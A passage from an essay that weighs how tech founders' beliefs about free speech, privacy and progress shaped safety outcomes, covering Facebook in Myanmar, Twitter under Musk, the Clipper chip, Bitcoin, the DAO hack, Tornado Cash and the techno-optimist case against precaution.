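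In the letter, Zuckerberg explained the motto "Move fast and break things". He wrote that a company that never breaks anything is probably moving too slowly, and that most companies slow down as they grow because they fear mistakes more than missed opportunities. Treating delay as a greater risk than error is sensible for software bugs that an engineer can fix in an hour, but many of the harms Facebook later faced were much harder to undo. Zuckerberg replaced the motto in 2014 with "Move fast with stable infrastructure" after finding that fixing bugs was slowing the company down.

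A letter that accompanies a share sale is weak evidence of what a founder believes. Zuckerberg's decision to turn down about $1 billion from Yahoo in 2006 is better evidence, although he may have expected Facebook to become worth more.

Andrew Bosworth, a Facebook vice-president who had helped create its news feed, wrote in an internal memo in June 2016 that anything that connects more people more often is "*de facto* good", according to a Santa Clara University article on the leak. He argued that this justified all the company's work on growth, including questionable ways of importing users' contacts. Bronner, in *Read the Controversial 2016 Facebook Memo*, quotes him acknowledging that connecting people might lead to a death from bullying or a terrorist attack planned with Facebook's tools. Bosworth posted the memo a day after Facebook Live had captured the fatal shooting of a man in Chicago.

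When BuzzFeed published the memo in 2018, Bosworth said he had never agreed with it and had written it to provoke debate. Zuckerberg said he and most of his colleagues had strongly disagreed with it. The memo is therefore poor evidence of company policy, but it does show that a senior executive had raised with staff the possibility that growth would lead to deaths, more than a year before the worst violence in Myanmar.

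### Myanmar

Facebook became popular in Myanmar so quickly that, according to United Nations investigators, it was the internet for most users. In July 2014 a false rape accusation spread on Facebook and set off riots in Mandalay that killed two people. The entrepreneur David Madden warned staff at Facebook's headquarters in 2015 that the platform risked playing the role radio had played in the Rwandan genocide. Reuters later found that in early 2015 only two people reviewing posts for the company could speak Burmese.

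In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. A year later UN investigators called Facebook's response to hate speech "slow and ineffective". Facebook had already commissioned an assessment from the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility (BSR). When it published the findings in November 2018, the company acknowledged that it had not done enough before that year to prevent people from using its platform to incite violence (Facebook, 2018).

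By then the company had 99 Burmese-speaking reviewers and had banned the army's commander-in-chief. Its systems found 63% of the hate speech it acted on in Myanmar before any user reported it, up from 13% in late 2017. That percentage doesn't account for hate speech that neither the systems nor users caught. In its later *Impact Assessment for Myanmar*, Meta says BSR's recommendations informed significant investments in moderation and in its human rights work.

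BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) also blamed deep-rooted prejudice, vague laws and a minority of users who exploited the platform. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) called the assessment anodyne and disputed press reports that treated it as a confession. The army had persecuted the Rohingya for decades before Facebook arrived, and nobody has established how much of the violence would have happened without the platform.

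Myanmar is the clearest case in which the beliefs in free expression and connection both failed. The Rohingya were a small, poor minority who could not answer a hostile majority and an army that ran covert Facebook pages, so the additional speech was mostly against them. Connecting people also helped those who already hated the Rohingya organise faster.

### The research disclosed in 2021

In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal began publishing internal documents that Frances Haugen had copied before leaving Facebook. According to a 2019 slide, Instagram, which Facebook owns, made body image worse for one in three teenage girls. Another slide gave the basis for such claims, which was that 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Among teenagers who reported suicidal thoughts, 13% of British users and 6% of American users traced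 those thoughts to Instagram.

These figures came from surveys that asked teenagers what had affected them, and people are often wrong about the causes of their own moods. Facebook replied that struggling girls more often said Instagram helped than hurt on 11 of the 12 problems it had asked about, all except body image. The documents therefore show that the company had been warned of a serious possible harm by 2019, but not how large the harm was.

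Facebook paused its plan for an Instagram for children under 13, and in 2024 it introduced teen accounts with stricter default settings. It had already tested hiding the number of likes on posts, which did not measurably improve teenagers' well-being. Executives told Zuckerberg that parents and the press would welcome the change anyway, and Facebook offered it as an option in 2021.

Other documents concerned the news feed, which Facebook had changed in 2018 to favour posts that friends and relatives discussed. The company appeared to be sacrificing some use for the sake of connection, as Zuckerberg said at the time that showing fewer viral videos had already cut use by about 50 million hours a day. The Journal reported that the company was also worried about a fall in comments and other interaction. Facebook's researchers later found that the new system rewarded outrage. According to a 2020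 memo, Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend one of their proposed fixes if it materially reduced the interaction the company was trying to increase.

### The end of fact-checking in the United States

Facebook began paying outside organisations to check facts in December 2016, after critics accused it of spreading false stories during the presidential election. On 7 January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, Zuckerberg ended the programme in the United States. Meta, as the company was now called, replaced it with notes written by users. It also relaxed its rules on posts about immigration and gender, used automated systems to look for only the most serious violations, and waited for a user to complain before acting on lesser ones. Zuckerberg admitted that Meta would catch "less bad stuff", but said that fewer innocent people would lose posts or accounts.

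Meta's figures for early 2025 show that mistaken removals in the United States fell by about half, while bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% of views on Facebook to 0.07–0.08%. Meta chose the definitions and did the counting, so these figures are not enough to judge whether the reduction in mistaken removals was worth the increase in bullying and harassment.

User-written notes, which Twitter first tried in 2021, directly apply the belief in more speech. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues found in 2025 that attaching a note to a post cut later reposts by nearly half. However, Yuwei Chuai and colleagues had found in 2024 that introducing the system did not significantly reduce engagement with misleading posts, probably because the notes arrived too late. Corrections seem to work when people see them, so the main obstacle is delay, as Brandeis's proviso would suggest.

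Zuckerberg had defended free expression in a speech at Georgetown University in October 2019, so his support for the principle predated Trump's second term. But principle alone does not easily explain the timing of the new policy. Trump had threatened in 2024 to imprison Zuckerberg, and when reporters asked whether the policy was a response to such threats, Trump answered "probably".

### The child-safety trials of 2026

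Juries began to rule on Meta's treatment of children in March 2026. On 24 March, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had harmed children's mental health and broken the state's consumer protection law (Lee, 2026, *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children*). The jury set penalties of $375 million, and in August a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, mostly for treatment services (CBS News, 2026, *New Mexico court orders Meta and Instagram to pay $567M*).

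A day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, was a substantial factor in harming a woman who had used their apps compulsively as a child. The jury awarded her $6 million, with Meta owing 70%, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Meta argued that Section 230 barred the claim because she was addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. The judge let the verdict stand, and Meta appealed in July. Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) quotes the company as saying that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app".

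The largest case was in Oakland, where four of the 29 states that had sued Meta went to trial in August. *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California* (Bansal, 2026) explained that the states alleged Meta had designed its apps to keep minors hooked despite what its own researchers had told it. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, testified that Meta consistently put profit before safety. On 26 August, while the head of Instagram was still testifying, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion over ten years to settle the claims of 47 states. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) notes that Meta's 2025 revenue was $201 billion, so the annual cost is less than 1% of sales.

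The settlement requires Meta to cut teenagers off after two hours a day, lock them out overnight and hide like counts by default, according to PPC Land (2026). About $5.3 billion of the money depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar limits and making their own payments. A commentary in Fortune (2026) called the deal a 1% tax and an attempt to constrain those rivals. It could also be a reasonable precaution, since teenagers may move to a competitor if only one company limits their use. Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial* reports that Meta settled with another plaintiff in October, during jury selection in Los Angeles.

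A separate New Mexico privacy case led to a much larger award. In September jurors found more than 43 million violations by Facebook, and on 21 October a judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) lists misinformation and hate speech among the subjects of the deception. But *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections* (Schuettler, 2026) reports that jurors rejected the claim that Facebook had lied about removing harmful content. Meta's spokesman defended its platforms as forums for free expression. That defence has little relevance to the child-safety cases, which concerned notifications, time limits and other features Meta designed itself.

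### Twitter before and after Musk

Twitter's early managers defended free speech more strongly than Facebook's. In 2012 its general manager in Britain called the company "the free speech wing of the free speech party". In February 2015 its chief executive, Dick Costolo, told staff that Twitter was terrible at dealing with abuse and losing users because of it. The company banned hateful conduct later that year, and during the pandemic it removed Covid-19 misinformation. In January 2021, after the attack on the Capitol, it banned Trump. Dorsey defended the ban but called it a dangerous precedent, so the company's rules had probably changed more than its founder's beliefs.

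Elon Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion on 27 October 2022, after saying he wanted to allow any speech the law allowed. He dismissed about half the staff within eight days, and by April 2023 he put the workforce at about 1,500, down from just under 8,000. According to figures obtained by Australia's online safety regulator, by May 2023 the number of trust and safety staff, including contractors, had fallen by 30%, and the number of engineers working on trust and safety by 80%. Replies to reports of hateful posts took 20% longer.

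*Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (2023), the best-known early measurement, tracked users who had posted hateful tweets between 1 October and 29 November 2022. The share of hate speech in their tweets quadrupled immediately after Musk bought Twitter, then settled above the previous month's highest level. Hateful tweets also became more common in a broader sample, while the volume of ordinary tweets stayed stable. The fourfold rise applies only to users who had posted hateful tweets, so it does not mean that the average user saw four times as much hate speech.

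*X-posing Free Speech* (2024) examined tweets containing any of 32 slurs from the month before and the month after Musk's takeover of Twitter. It found more hateful content after the takeover, particularly about LGBTQ people and liberals, and more interaction among the users who posted it. Keyword searches count posts that quote a slur to condemn it, and they miss abuse that contains no slur. Musk replied to this sort of evidence in November 2022 by saying that hate speech was getting fewer views, which could be true even if the number of hateful posts had risen.

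A longer study by Daniel Hickey and colleagues, published in *PLOS ONE* in 2025, found that hate speech was still about 50% more common in spring 2023 than in the months before Musk bought Twitter. The increase began shortly before the purchase, and the researchers did not attribute it to any particular policy.

The sale is the nearest thing to an experiment on an owner's beliefs, because the product, its users and American law stayed much the same immediately afterwards. But too much else changed to isolate the effect of Musk's views on speech. He cut staff, began selling verification badges and restored banned accounts. The United States also held midterm elections on 8 November, and trolls coordinated to post slurs to test the new management. The first jump in hate speech came before the mass layoffs and the general amnesty for banned accounts, so users' expectations of Musk probably contributed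 more to it than anything he had done by then. None of these studies used a similar platform whose owner had not changed as a control.

### What advertising and legal immunity explain

A sceptic can explain much of this record by financial incentives rather than ideology. Facebook and Twitter sold advertising, so they wanted more users and wanted them to stay longer. Section 230 made it cheaper to ignore harm between users than to prevent it. On this account, firms neglect a harm until advertisers, journalists or governments make that expensive.

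Outside pressure explains Facebook's conduct better than its mission does. The company hired Burmese speakers in large numbers only after international criticism, and it accepted strict limits on teenagers' use in the middle of a trial. It started fact-checking when critics blamed it for Trump's first victory and stopped after his second. A constant belief in free expression can't explain a policy that changed direction twice. Outside pressure also explains Twitter's conduct before 2022, when abuse was driving away users and worrying advertisers.

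Belief explains some of Facebook's behavior that revenue does not. In 2019 the company refused to fact-check politicians' advertisements, although Zuckerberg expected them to bring in less than 0.5% of the next year's revenue and the decision drew months of criticism. Fear of angering politicians may have mattered too. Belief also helps explain why Facebook's managers were slow to look for harm in Myanmar, where the company earned little, since people who think connection is good have less reason to check for its other effects.

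Musk's conduct at Twitter is the hardest case to explain by legal or commercial incentives. The company's legal immunity did not change when he bought it, and advertisers wanted more moderation, but he reduced it. In July 2023 he said that advertising revenue had fallen by about half. When large advertisers left that November, he publicly told them to "go fuck yourself". Cutting moderators saved some wages, but far less than the revenue he lost.

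It is less clear that a belief in free speech led to these losses. In December 2022 Musk suspended several journalists who had reported on an account that tracked his private jet. Rest of World, a technology magazine, found that Twitter fully complied with 83% of requests from governments and courts in his first six months, up from about half before. That fits his promise to follow the law, but not Barlow's hope of keeping governments out. Musk may also have valued political influence more than the advertising revenue, which he was rich enough to lose.

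## Cypherpunk ideas and safety in cryptocurrency

The cypherpunks were mostly programmers and cryptographers, and they first met in the San Francisco Bay Area in September 1992. Barlow asked governments to leave the internet alone and trusted its users to behave well, whereas the cypherpunks wanted software that would protect people even if governments and strangers behaved badly.

### Mathematics instead of self-government

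At that meeting Timothy May, a former Intel engineer, read out his 1988 essay *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto*. He predicted that encryption would let people talk, trade and sign contracts without learning each other's legal names, and that governments would lose much of their power to tax and control business. May expected officials to object that drug dealers and tax evaders would use the technology, and he conceded that many such concerns would be valid. He wrote that anonymous markets would sell stolen secrets and might even arrange assassinations. "But this will not halt the spread of crypto anarchy," he added, a prediction that leaves open whether the harm would be worth it.

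Eric Hughes, another founder, gave a better justification in *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* (1993). He defined privacy as the power to choose what to reveal about oneself. Someone who buys a magazine with cash has this power, because the shop assistant doesn't need a name. Electronic payments take it away unless they are anonymous by design. Hughes thought governments and companies gain by passing on what they know about people, so nobody should expect them to grant privacy out of kindness. His answer was "Cypherpunks write code". He argued that nobody could shut down a program once enough people were running it.

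The cypherpunks were trying to write software that no one could control years before Lessig warned about the power of whoever controls it. They feared surveillance more than crime, trusted encryption as the remedy, and left decisions to whoever held the key. They did not all share May's politics. He wrote that many people on the group's mailing list only wanted privacy, and that others hoped to weaken multinational corporations. Hughes admitted that mathematics was not quite enough, because privacy depends on other people agreeing to use the same tools.

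### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted telephone calls. The American government worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, and persuaded the company to switch to a new chip, Clipper, which the National Security Agency (NSA) had designed. The White House made the plan public in April 1993.

Every Clipper chip had its own secret key, and two government agencies would each hold one part of it. At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data containing the key to that call, encrypted with the chip's own key. Police with a court order could collect the two parts, decrypt the block and listen. To stop people from leaving the block out, the receiving chip did not work until it received a valid one.

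Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's own laboratories, found a way to make encrypted calls that the police could not unlock. As he recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011), the receiving chip checked blocks with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values, so a caller could try fake blocks until one passed. The New York Times put the story on its front page in 1994.

Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, who work for a think tank that favours strong encryption, called this the "final death blow" to Clipper in *Doomed to Repeat History* (2015). Blaze thinks the plan would have failed anyway, because a database of everyone's keys would have been an attractive target and Clipper required expensive hardware when software encryption was becoming almost free. The government tried several variants before it gave up, and in September 1999 it lifted nearly all its limits on exporting retail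 encryption products.

The evidence suggests that the cypherpunks had help from people with more money, although they could take this outcome as proof that a state cannot control mathematics. Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, which draws on interviews with about a dozen people involved in the dispute, concludes that the software industry decided it. Microsoft and its allies argued that foreign customers would not buy American products if the US government could get the encryption keys. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who advised the FBI, told Jarvis and Martin that PGP, the free encryption program that activists most admired, had "no impact at all" because it was too hard to use. Stewart Baker, the NSA's former chief lawyer, thought privacy groups were much more formidable with Silicon Valley behind them. The interviewees had reputations to defend, and another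 former NSA official gave more credit to the courts, where a federal judge had ruled in 1996 that source code is a form of speech.

Strong encryption also hindered the police less than either side had expected. In the latest annual figures available to Blaze in 2011, investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretap cases, and it never prevented them from recovering the evidence. They could often get the same information from a computer at one end of the conversation.

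### Bitcoin as a view of risk

People can copy digital money and spend it twice, so a company usually keeps the accounts to prevent this. In 2008 someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto objected that the whole currency then depends on that company. Nakamoto's *Bitcoin* proposed a public ledger that many computers would keep together, and cited earlier work by Adam Back and Wei Dai, two contributors to the cypherpunk mailing list.

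An owner spends bitcoin by signing the payment with a private key. Computers called miners gather payments into blocks and compete to solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computing power, although anyone can check the answer at once. Each block contains a digital fingerprint of the previous one. The network accepts the chain of blocks that took the most computing work, so to alter an old payment, an attacker would have to redo that block and every later one, and then overtake the other miners.

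An attacker finds the next block with probability *q*, and honest miners find it with probability *p*. If *q* is smaller than *p*, an attacker who is *z* blocks behind has a (*q*/*p*)^*z* chance of ever catching up. An attacker with 10% of the computing power who is five blocks behind therefore has a (1/9)^5 chance, or about one in 59,000. Nakamoto then allowed for blocks the attacker might prepare in secret while the recipient waits. To keep the risk below 0.1%, the recipient should wait for five blocks if the attacker has 10% of the computing power, 24 if it is 30%, and 340 if it is 45%. An attacker with half or more of the computing power will always catch up eventually.

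This design removes some risks that the cypherpunks cared about. Bitcoin has no operator that could go bankrupt or be ordered by a government to freeze an account. Police who want to seize coins have to obtain the key. But owners have to keep their keys safe themselves, and no bank can replace a lost one. The programmer Stefan Thomas lost the password to a device holding the keys to 7,002 bitcoins, which were worth about $220 million when The New York Times reported his story in 2021.

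Nakamoto thought about fraud mainly from the seller's side. Banks can reverse payments, so a dishonest customer can take the goods and get the money back. Irreversible payments prevent this but leave an honest customer with no remedy against a dishonest seller. Nakamoto suggested holding the money in escrow until both sides were satisfied. If they disagree, however, they have to trust somebody to decide whether the goods arrived.

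Many buyers did not want to manage their own keys and left their coins with exchanges, which brought back the risk that a central operator would fail. Mt. Gox, then one of the largest exchanges, collapsed in 2014 after losing about 850,000 bitcoins, of which it later found 200,000.

### The DAO and "code is law"

Ethereum, which the programmer Vitalik Buterin proposed in 2013, applies Bitcoin's approach to programs as well as payments. Its users can publish "smart contracts", programs that hold money and pay it out under fixed rules. Some enthusiasts said that "code is law", meaning that whatever the program allows is permitted and no court needs to interpret it.

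The DAO was an investment fund based on these ideas. The start-up Slock.it designed it in about 900 lines of code. Investors paid in ether, Ethereum's currency, and received tokens that let them vote on which projects to support. *Experiments in Algorithmic Governance* (DuPont, 2017) reports that the fund had collected about 12 million ether by 28 May 2016, or 14% of all the ether in existence. It values this at $250 million, while *Blockchain-based Venture Capital Fund Hacked for $60 Million* (Morris, 2016) gives a figure of more than $150 million. The figures probably differ because ether's price was rising. The fund's website stated that no explanation of the terms could add to what was in the code.

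Three researchers called for a moratorium on 26 May because of weaknesses in the DAO's voting rules. In early June, programmers found a separate bug that affected many Ethereum contracts. Slock.it's Stephan Tual replied that no DAO funds were at risk, according to CoinDesk's *Leaderless DAO Put to the Test Following Ethereum Vulnerability* (2016). On 17 June, three days after that article appeared, someone used the bug to take about a third of the fund's money.

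The contract allowed investors to leave by splitting off their share into a new fund. The attack worked like this:

1. The attacker asked to split, and The DAO moved the attacker's share of ether to a new fund.
2. The DAO then tried to pay a reward due to the departing investor. On Ethereum, sending money to a contract also runs that contract's code.
3. The attacker's code used this moment to ask for the same split again.
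4. The DAO had not yet reduced the attacker's balance to zero, so it moved the share a second time, and the cycle repeated.

According to DAO Wiki, the flaw depends on a contract paying before it updates the balance, like a bank clerk who hands over cash before recording the withdrawal. Updating the balance first would have prevented it.

The attacker took about 3.64 million ether, then worth over $60 million, but the rules of the new fund holding it prevented anyone from withdrawing it for about 27 days. Meanwhile, friendly hackers used the same method to rescue part of what was left. Buterin, who announced the attack in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (2016), advised programmers to avoid creating contracts that held more than about $10 million until they had better tools.

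Ethereum's developers then proposed a hard fork, a software change that would rewrite the ledger to take the ether back. In an open letter, someone claiming to be the attacker called this a seizure of property obtained under the terms of a smart contract. The fund's own terms gave that argument some support. Supporters of the fork answered that investors had agreed to finance projects, not to reward whoever found a bug. They also had practical reasons to act. The stolen ether was still locked, so they could return it without taking money from an innocent third party, and leaving it alone would have given a thief roughly 4% of the currency.

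Opponents worried that if developers could reverse this theft, other victims and governments would ask them to reverse more transactions. The Ethereum Classic declaration, which some of them published that August, admitted that the rescue "felt right", but argued that a blockchain is valuable because nobody can change its history or treat one person's coins differently from another's. Critics also complained of conflicts of interest, according to Fortune (2016), and Buterin had lent his name to The DAO as a curator.

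The developers held a vote in which each ether counted as one vote. Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done* reported 87% in favour, but Osterrieder (2025) puts turnout at only 5.5%. The result decided the default setting in Geth, the foundation's own Ethereum software, as Wilcke (2016) had announced in *To fork or not to fork*. This gave a small vote a lot of influence, because many people accept defaults. Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer, had warned in *The Ethereum DAO Bailout Needs A Coin Vote* that official releases in a controversy are "highly persuasive at best, coercive at worst".

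On 20 July the fork moved about 12 million ether into a contract from which investors could reclaim their money. Buterin wrote in *Hard Fork Completed* (2016) that roughly 85% of miners joined the new chain. The others continued the original chain as Ethereum Classic, on which the attacker kept the ether. According to Osterrieder, attackers gained a majority of Ethereum Classic's computing power three times in 2020. Its supporters still held that nobody may rewrite the ledger, but they had too few miners to enforce that principle.

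DuPont observed that during the crisis The DAO's supporters fell back on the personal connections and argument that the code was supposed to replace. But the fork did not lead to regular rescues. In November 2017 a bug froze about 514,000 ether in wallets made by Parity, a company co-founded by Ethereum co-founder Gavin Wood. Parity's developers proposed a way to recover the coins, but a majority in a vote weighted by ether opposed it, and the coins stayed frozen. Parity had influence and a lot to lose, so self-interest among insiders can't fully explain when Ethereum's users were willing to intervene. The amount may explain it better, since the frozen coins were only about half a percent of all ether.

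### Tornado Cash and the price of privacy

Anyone can read the Bitcoin and Ethereum ledgers, so a person who learns who owns one address can often trace that owner's other payments. Nakamoto had warned of this. In 2019, Roman Storm, Roman Semenov and Alexey Pertsev launched Tornado Cash, a cypherpunk solution to the problem. Users deposited a standard amount of ether in a shared pool and kept a secret code. Later they could withdraw the same amount to a new address by proving that they knew a valid code, without revealing which deposit was theirs. In 2020 the developers gave up their power to change the main contracts.

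In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, which made it illegal for Americans to use. The Treasury said criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the service, including over $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. The tracing firm Elliptic estimated that roughly $7 billion in total had passed through it, of which at least $1.5 billion came from crime. Other users had good reasons for secrecy. Buterin said he had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine so that the Russian government would not see who received the money.

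Six users, funded by the American exchange Coinbase, sued the Treasury over the sanctions. In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The sanctions law lets the government block property, and the judges held that software nobody can own or alter is not property. They accepted that criminals' use of the software was a real problem but left it to Congress. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

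Authorities could prosecute the developers more easily than they could stop the code. A Dutch court convicted Pertsev of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. The judges found that he had helped build a tool with no barriers to criminals and was responsible even though it ran by itself. He appealed. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and to evade sanctions. Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction, and in March 2026 prosecutors said they wanted to retry him on the undecided charges.

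Storm's supporters repeat the argument from the 1990s that code is speech. Prosecutors replied that he had done more than publish code, because he had also run a website for customers and hoped to profit from it. Hughes was right that a government would struggle to shut down a widely distributed program. But Goldsmith and Wu's answer to Barlow also applies here, because a government can still arrest the people who write such programs.

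### What thieves and fraudsters take

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, reported in December 2025 that thieves had stolen more than $3.4 billion so far that year. North Korean hackers took at least $2 billion of this, including about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February. Chainalysis separately estimated that scams and fraud brought in $17 billion in 2025. The company sells its services to police forces and exchanges, so it has an interest in drawing attention to crime, but its totals miss thefts that nobody has reported or traced.

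On these figures, fraud costs people about five times as much as theft. Encryption does little to prevent fraud, because victims of a fake investment or romance usually sign the payments themselves. Banks also fail many fraud victims, but they can sometimes stop or recover a transfer.

Defenders of open systems reply that public failures have made the code safer. Osterrieder credits the DAO attack with creating the modern smart contract auditing industry. Programmers now learn to update a balance before sending a payment, use shared libraries that others have tested, and pay $200,000 to $1 million for a professional audit. Some of The DAO's recovered money is also paying for such work. In early 2026, about 75,000 ether that investors never claimed, then worth nearly $220 million, became a security fund, according to Value The Markets' *Remembering The DAO Hack*.

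Chainalysis's figures give this reply some support. Losses from financial services that run on smart contracts stayed fairly low in 2024 and 2025, although customers had put more money into them. The Bybit thieves got in without exploiting a flaw in a contract. They broke into a computer belonging to a developer at the company that supplied Bybit's wallet software, and altered what Bybit's staff saw when they approved a transfer. So the code has probably improved, but the people who maintain and use it remain vulnerable. Unlike The DAO's investors, the customers who lost money while the industry learned these lessons usually did not get it back.

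### Accepting custody and regulation

Coinbase, the largest American cryptocurrency firm, never followed the cypherpunk model closely. Founded in 2012, it kept customers' keys for them and sought licences early. By 2019 it had $255 million of insurance, though this covered only the small share of coins it kept online. In January 2024 the US approved investment funds that hold bitcoin, and most of them chose Coinbase to look after the coins. In December 2025 a federal regulator gave five firms, including Circle and Ripple, conditional approval for national trust banks.

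The GENIUS Act, which became law in July 2025, went further. It covers stablecoins, tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Issuers must back every token with cash, short-term government debt or similar assets, and check for money laundering. They must also be able to freeze or destroy tokens when a lawful order requires it. Hughes and May had wanted to make that impossible, but much of the industry lobbied for the law.

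The market explains most of the shift. Few of these firms' founders had to abandon a principle, because many arrived after bitcoin became valuable and wanted to build ordinary financial companies. Their customers also came to include pension funds and banks, which need a regulated custodian, and the collapse of the exchange FTX in 2022 gave smaller investors a reason to want one too.

Founders' beliefs still made some difference when firms faced the same rule. In 2015 New York began to require a licence for cryptocurrency businesses. Coinbase applied and received one. Kraken, a rival exchange founded by the libertarian Jesse Powell, left the state, but it also said that complying would cost more than its New York customers were worth. ShapeShift is a clearer case, because its founder, Erik Voorhees, withdrew it from New York over his objection to collecting customers' personal details. Under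 legal pressure, the company began asking for identification in 2018. In 2021 it dropped the requirement by sending trades through smart contracts instead of handling them itself, and announced that it would dissolve and let token holders run the service. Voorhees had kept his beliefs while he could not act on them, although the new arrangement also saved him the expense of compliance.

Coinbase has not accepted every rule either. In January 2026 its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, withdrew his support from a Senate bill on cryptocurrency markets, and the banking committee postponed its vote. He objected that the bill would give the government too much access to people's financial records, a privacy concern Hughes would have recognised. He also objected to limits on the rewards firms could pay customers for holding stablecoins, which brought Coinbase about $910 million in revenue in 2024.

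## Techno-optimism and the case against precaution

In 1988, Max More and Tom Bell, two graduate students in California, founded the magazine *Extropy*. Hal Finney, the programmer who received the first bitcoin payment, wrote for it. Its readers called themselves Extropians. They hoped that technology would overcome ageing, scarcity and the limits of the human mind, and like the cyber-libertarians they preferred markets to central planning. People who agreed that technology could transform humanity still came to opposite conclusions about its dangers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, took part in the Extropians' mailing list in the 1990s and later became the best-known advocate of halting AI development.

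### From the Extropians to e/acc

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, a keynote participant in a 2004 summit held by More's Extropy Institute, brought similar ideas to a much larger audience. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he argued that progress keeps speeding up because each generation of technology helps to build the next, which he called the law of accelerating returns. He expected machines to match human intelligence by 2029. He took the dangers of technology more seriously than many of his later admirers, and devoted a chapter of the book to engineered diseases, self-replicating machines and hostile AI.

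The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen cited Kurzweil's law in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which he posted on his firm's website on 16 October 2023. Fortune quoted his belief that the world's population could easily reach 50 billion and then grow further as people settled other planets (Jones, 2023). Andreessen also listed his enemies, which according to Prospect magazine included the precautionary principle, tech ethics, risk management, and "trust and safety", the industry's name for the teams that deal with abuse.

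Andreessen presented his philosophy as neither political nor utopian. Meyer (2023) disagreed on both counts in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. In a podcast that their firm reposted in January 2026, Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discussed the manifesto as an answer to pessimism about technology.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a strand of techno-optimism whose supporters want AI developed as fast as possible. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, writing as "Beff Jezos", and a few others named it online in 2022. Verdon argued that physics favours systems that capture and use more energy, and that capitalism and AI continue a process that began with the first living cells. Even if he is right about the physics, it does not follow that people should help the process along, because physics also favours harmful events such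 as landslides. Verdon also has a commercial interest in rapid development, since he runs a start-up that designs AI chips.

### Progress, markets and steering

Techno-optimists often conflate the claims that progress has been good on balance, that markets correct its harms, and that nobody can or should steer its direction. A person can accept any of these and reject the others.

The evidence that progress has been good is very strong. Average life expectancy worldwide rose from about 32 years in 1900 to about 71 in 2021. In his November 2023 essay "My techno-optimism", Buterin pointed out that even the two world wars look small beside this improvement. But a good average is weak evidence that any particular invention will be good, just as the pharmaceutical industry's overall record is weak evidence that a new drug is safe.

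The claim about markets is weaker. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) quotes Andreessen's view that "everything good is downstream of growth" and that more technology can solve any material problem. Buterin agreed that new technology often repairs the damage done by older technology, but denied that this happens automatically. London's air became cleaner after the Great Smog of 1952 killed thousands and Parliament restricted coal smoke. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals destroying it. Companies invented the cleaner substitutes, but they had little reason to sell them while the harmful products were cheaper and legal.

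Andreessen can't consistently claim that nobody can steer technology, because he also blames officials for stopping the spread of nuclear power. His better argument, taken from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that officials shouldn't steer it. Knowledge about what people need is scattered among millions of buyers and inventors, so a central planner will usually choose worse than a market does. This is a good reason not to let officials design products, but a weaker one for letting a company release something that harms people who never bought it, since the price doesn't reflect that harm.

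### Four premises against precaution

The case against precaution rests on the premises that delay leads to deaths, that early fears are usually wrong, that rules favour incumbents, and that rivals will not wait.

Andreessen wrote that if slowing AI leads to deaths it could have prevented, those deaths are "a form of murder". Nuclear power is the best historical example of a deadly delay. Coal kills several hundred times as many people as nuclear power per unit of electricity, mostly through air pollution, even counting the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. After Fukushima in 2011, Germany began closing its reactors early and burned more coal as a result. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the additional pollution was killing about 1,100 people a year.

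The thalidomide case supports precaution. A West German company began selling the drug as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in dozens of countries gave it to pregnant women. In September 1960 an American firm applied to sell it in the United States. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking for better evidence of safety, and the firm complained repeatedly about the delay. By the time the German company withdrew the drug in late 1961, it had caused severe malformations in roughly 10,000 babies worldwide. The United States had 17 known cases, mostly from samples the American firm had given to doctors.

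Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that new drugs work. The economist Sam Peltzman later calculated that the requirement more than halved the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year, with little improvement in their quality. Delaying a product can therefore save lives or lead to deaths, and the premise supports acceleration only if the product would have done more good than harm during the delay.

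Defenders of the second premise can point to genetic engineering. In 1974 biologists paused some experiments because they feared creating dangerous microbes. The feared epidemics did not occur, and by 1982 people with diabetes could buy insulin made by engineered bacteria.

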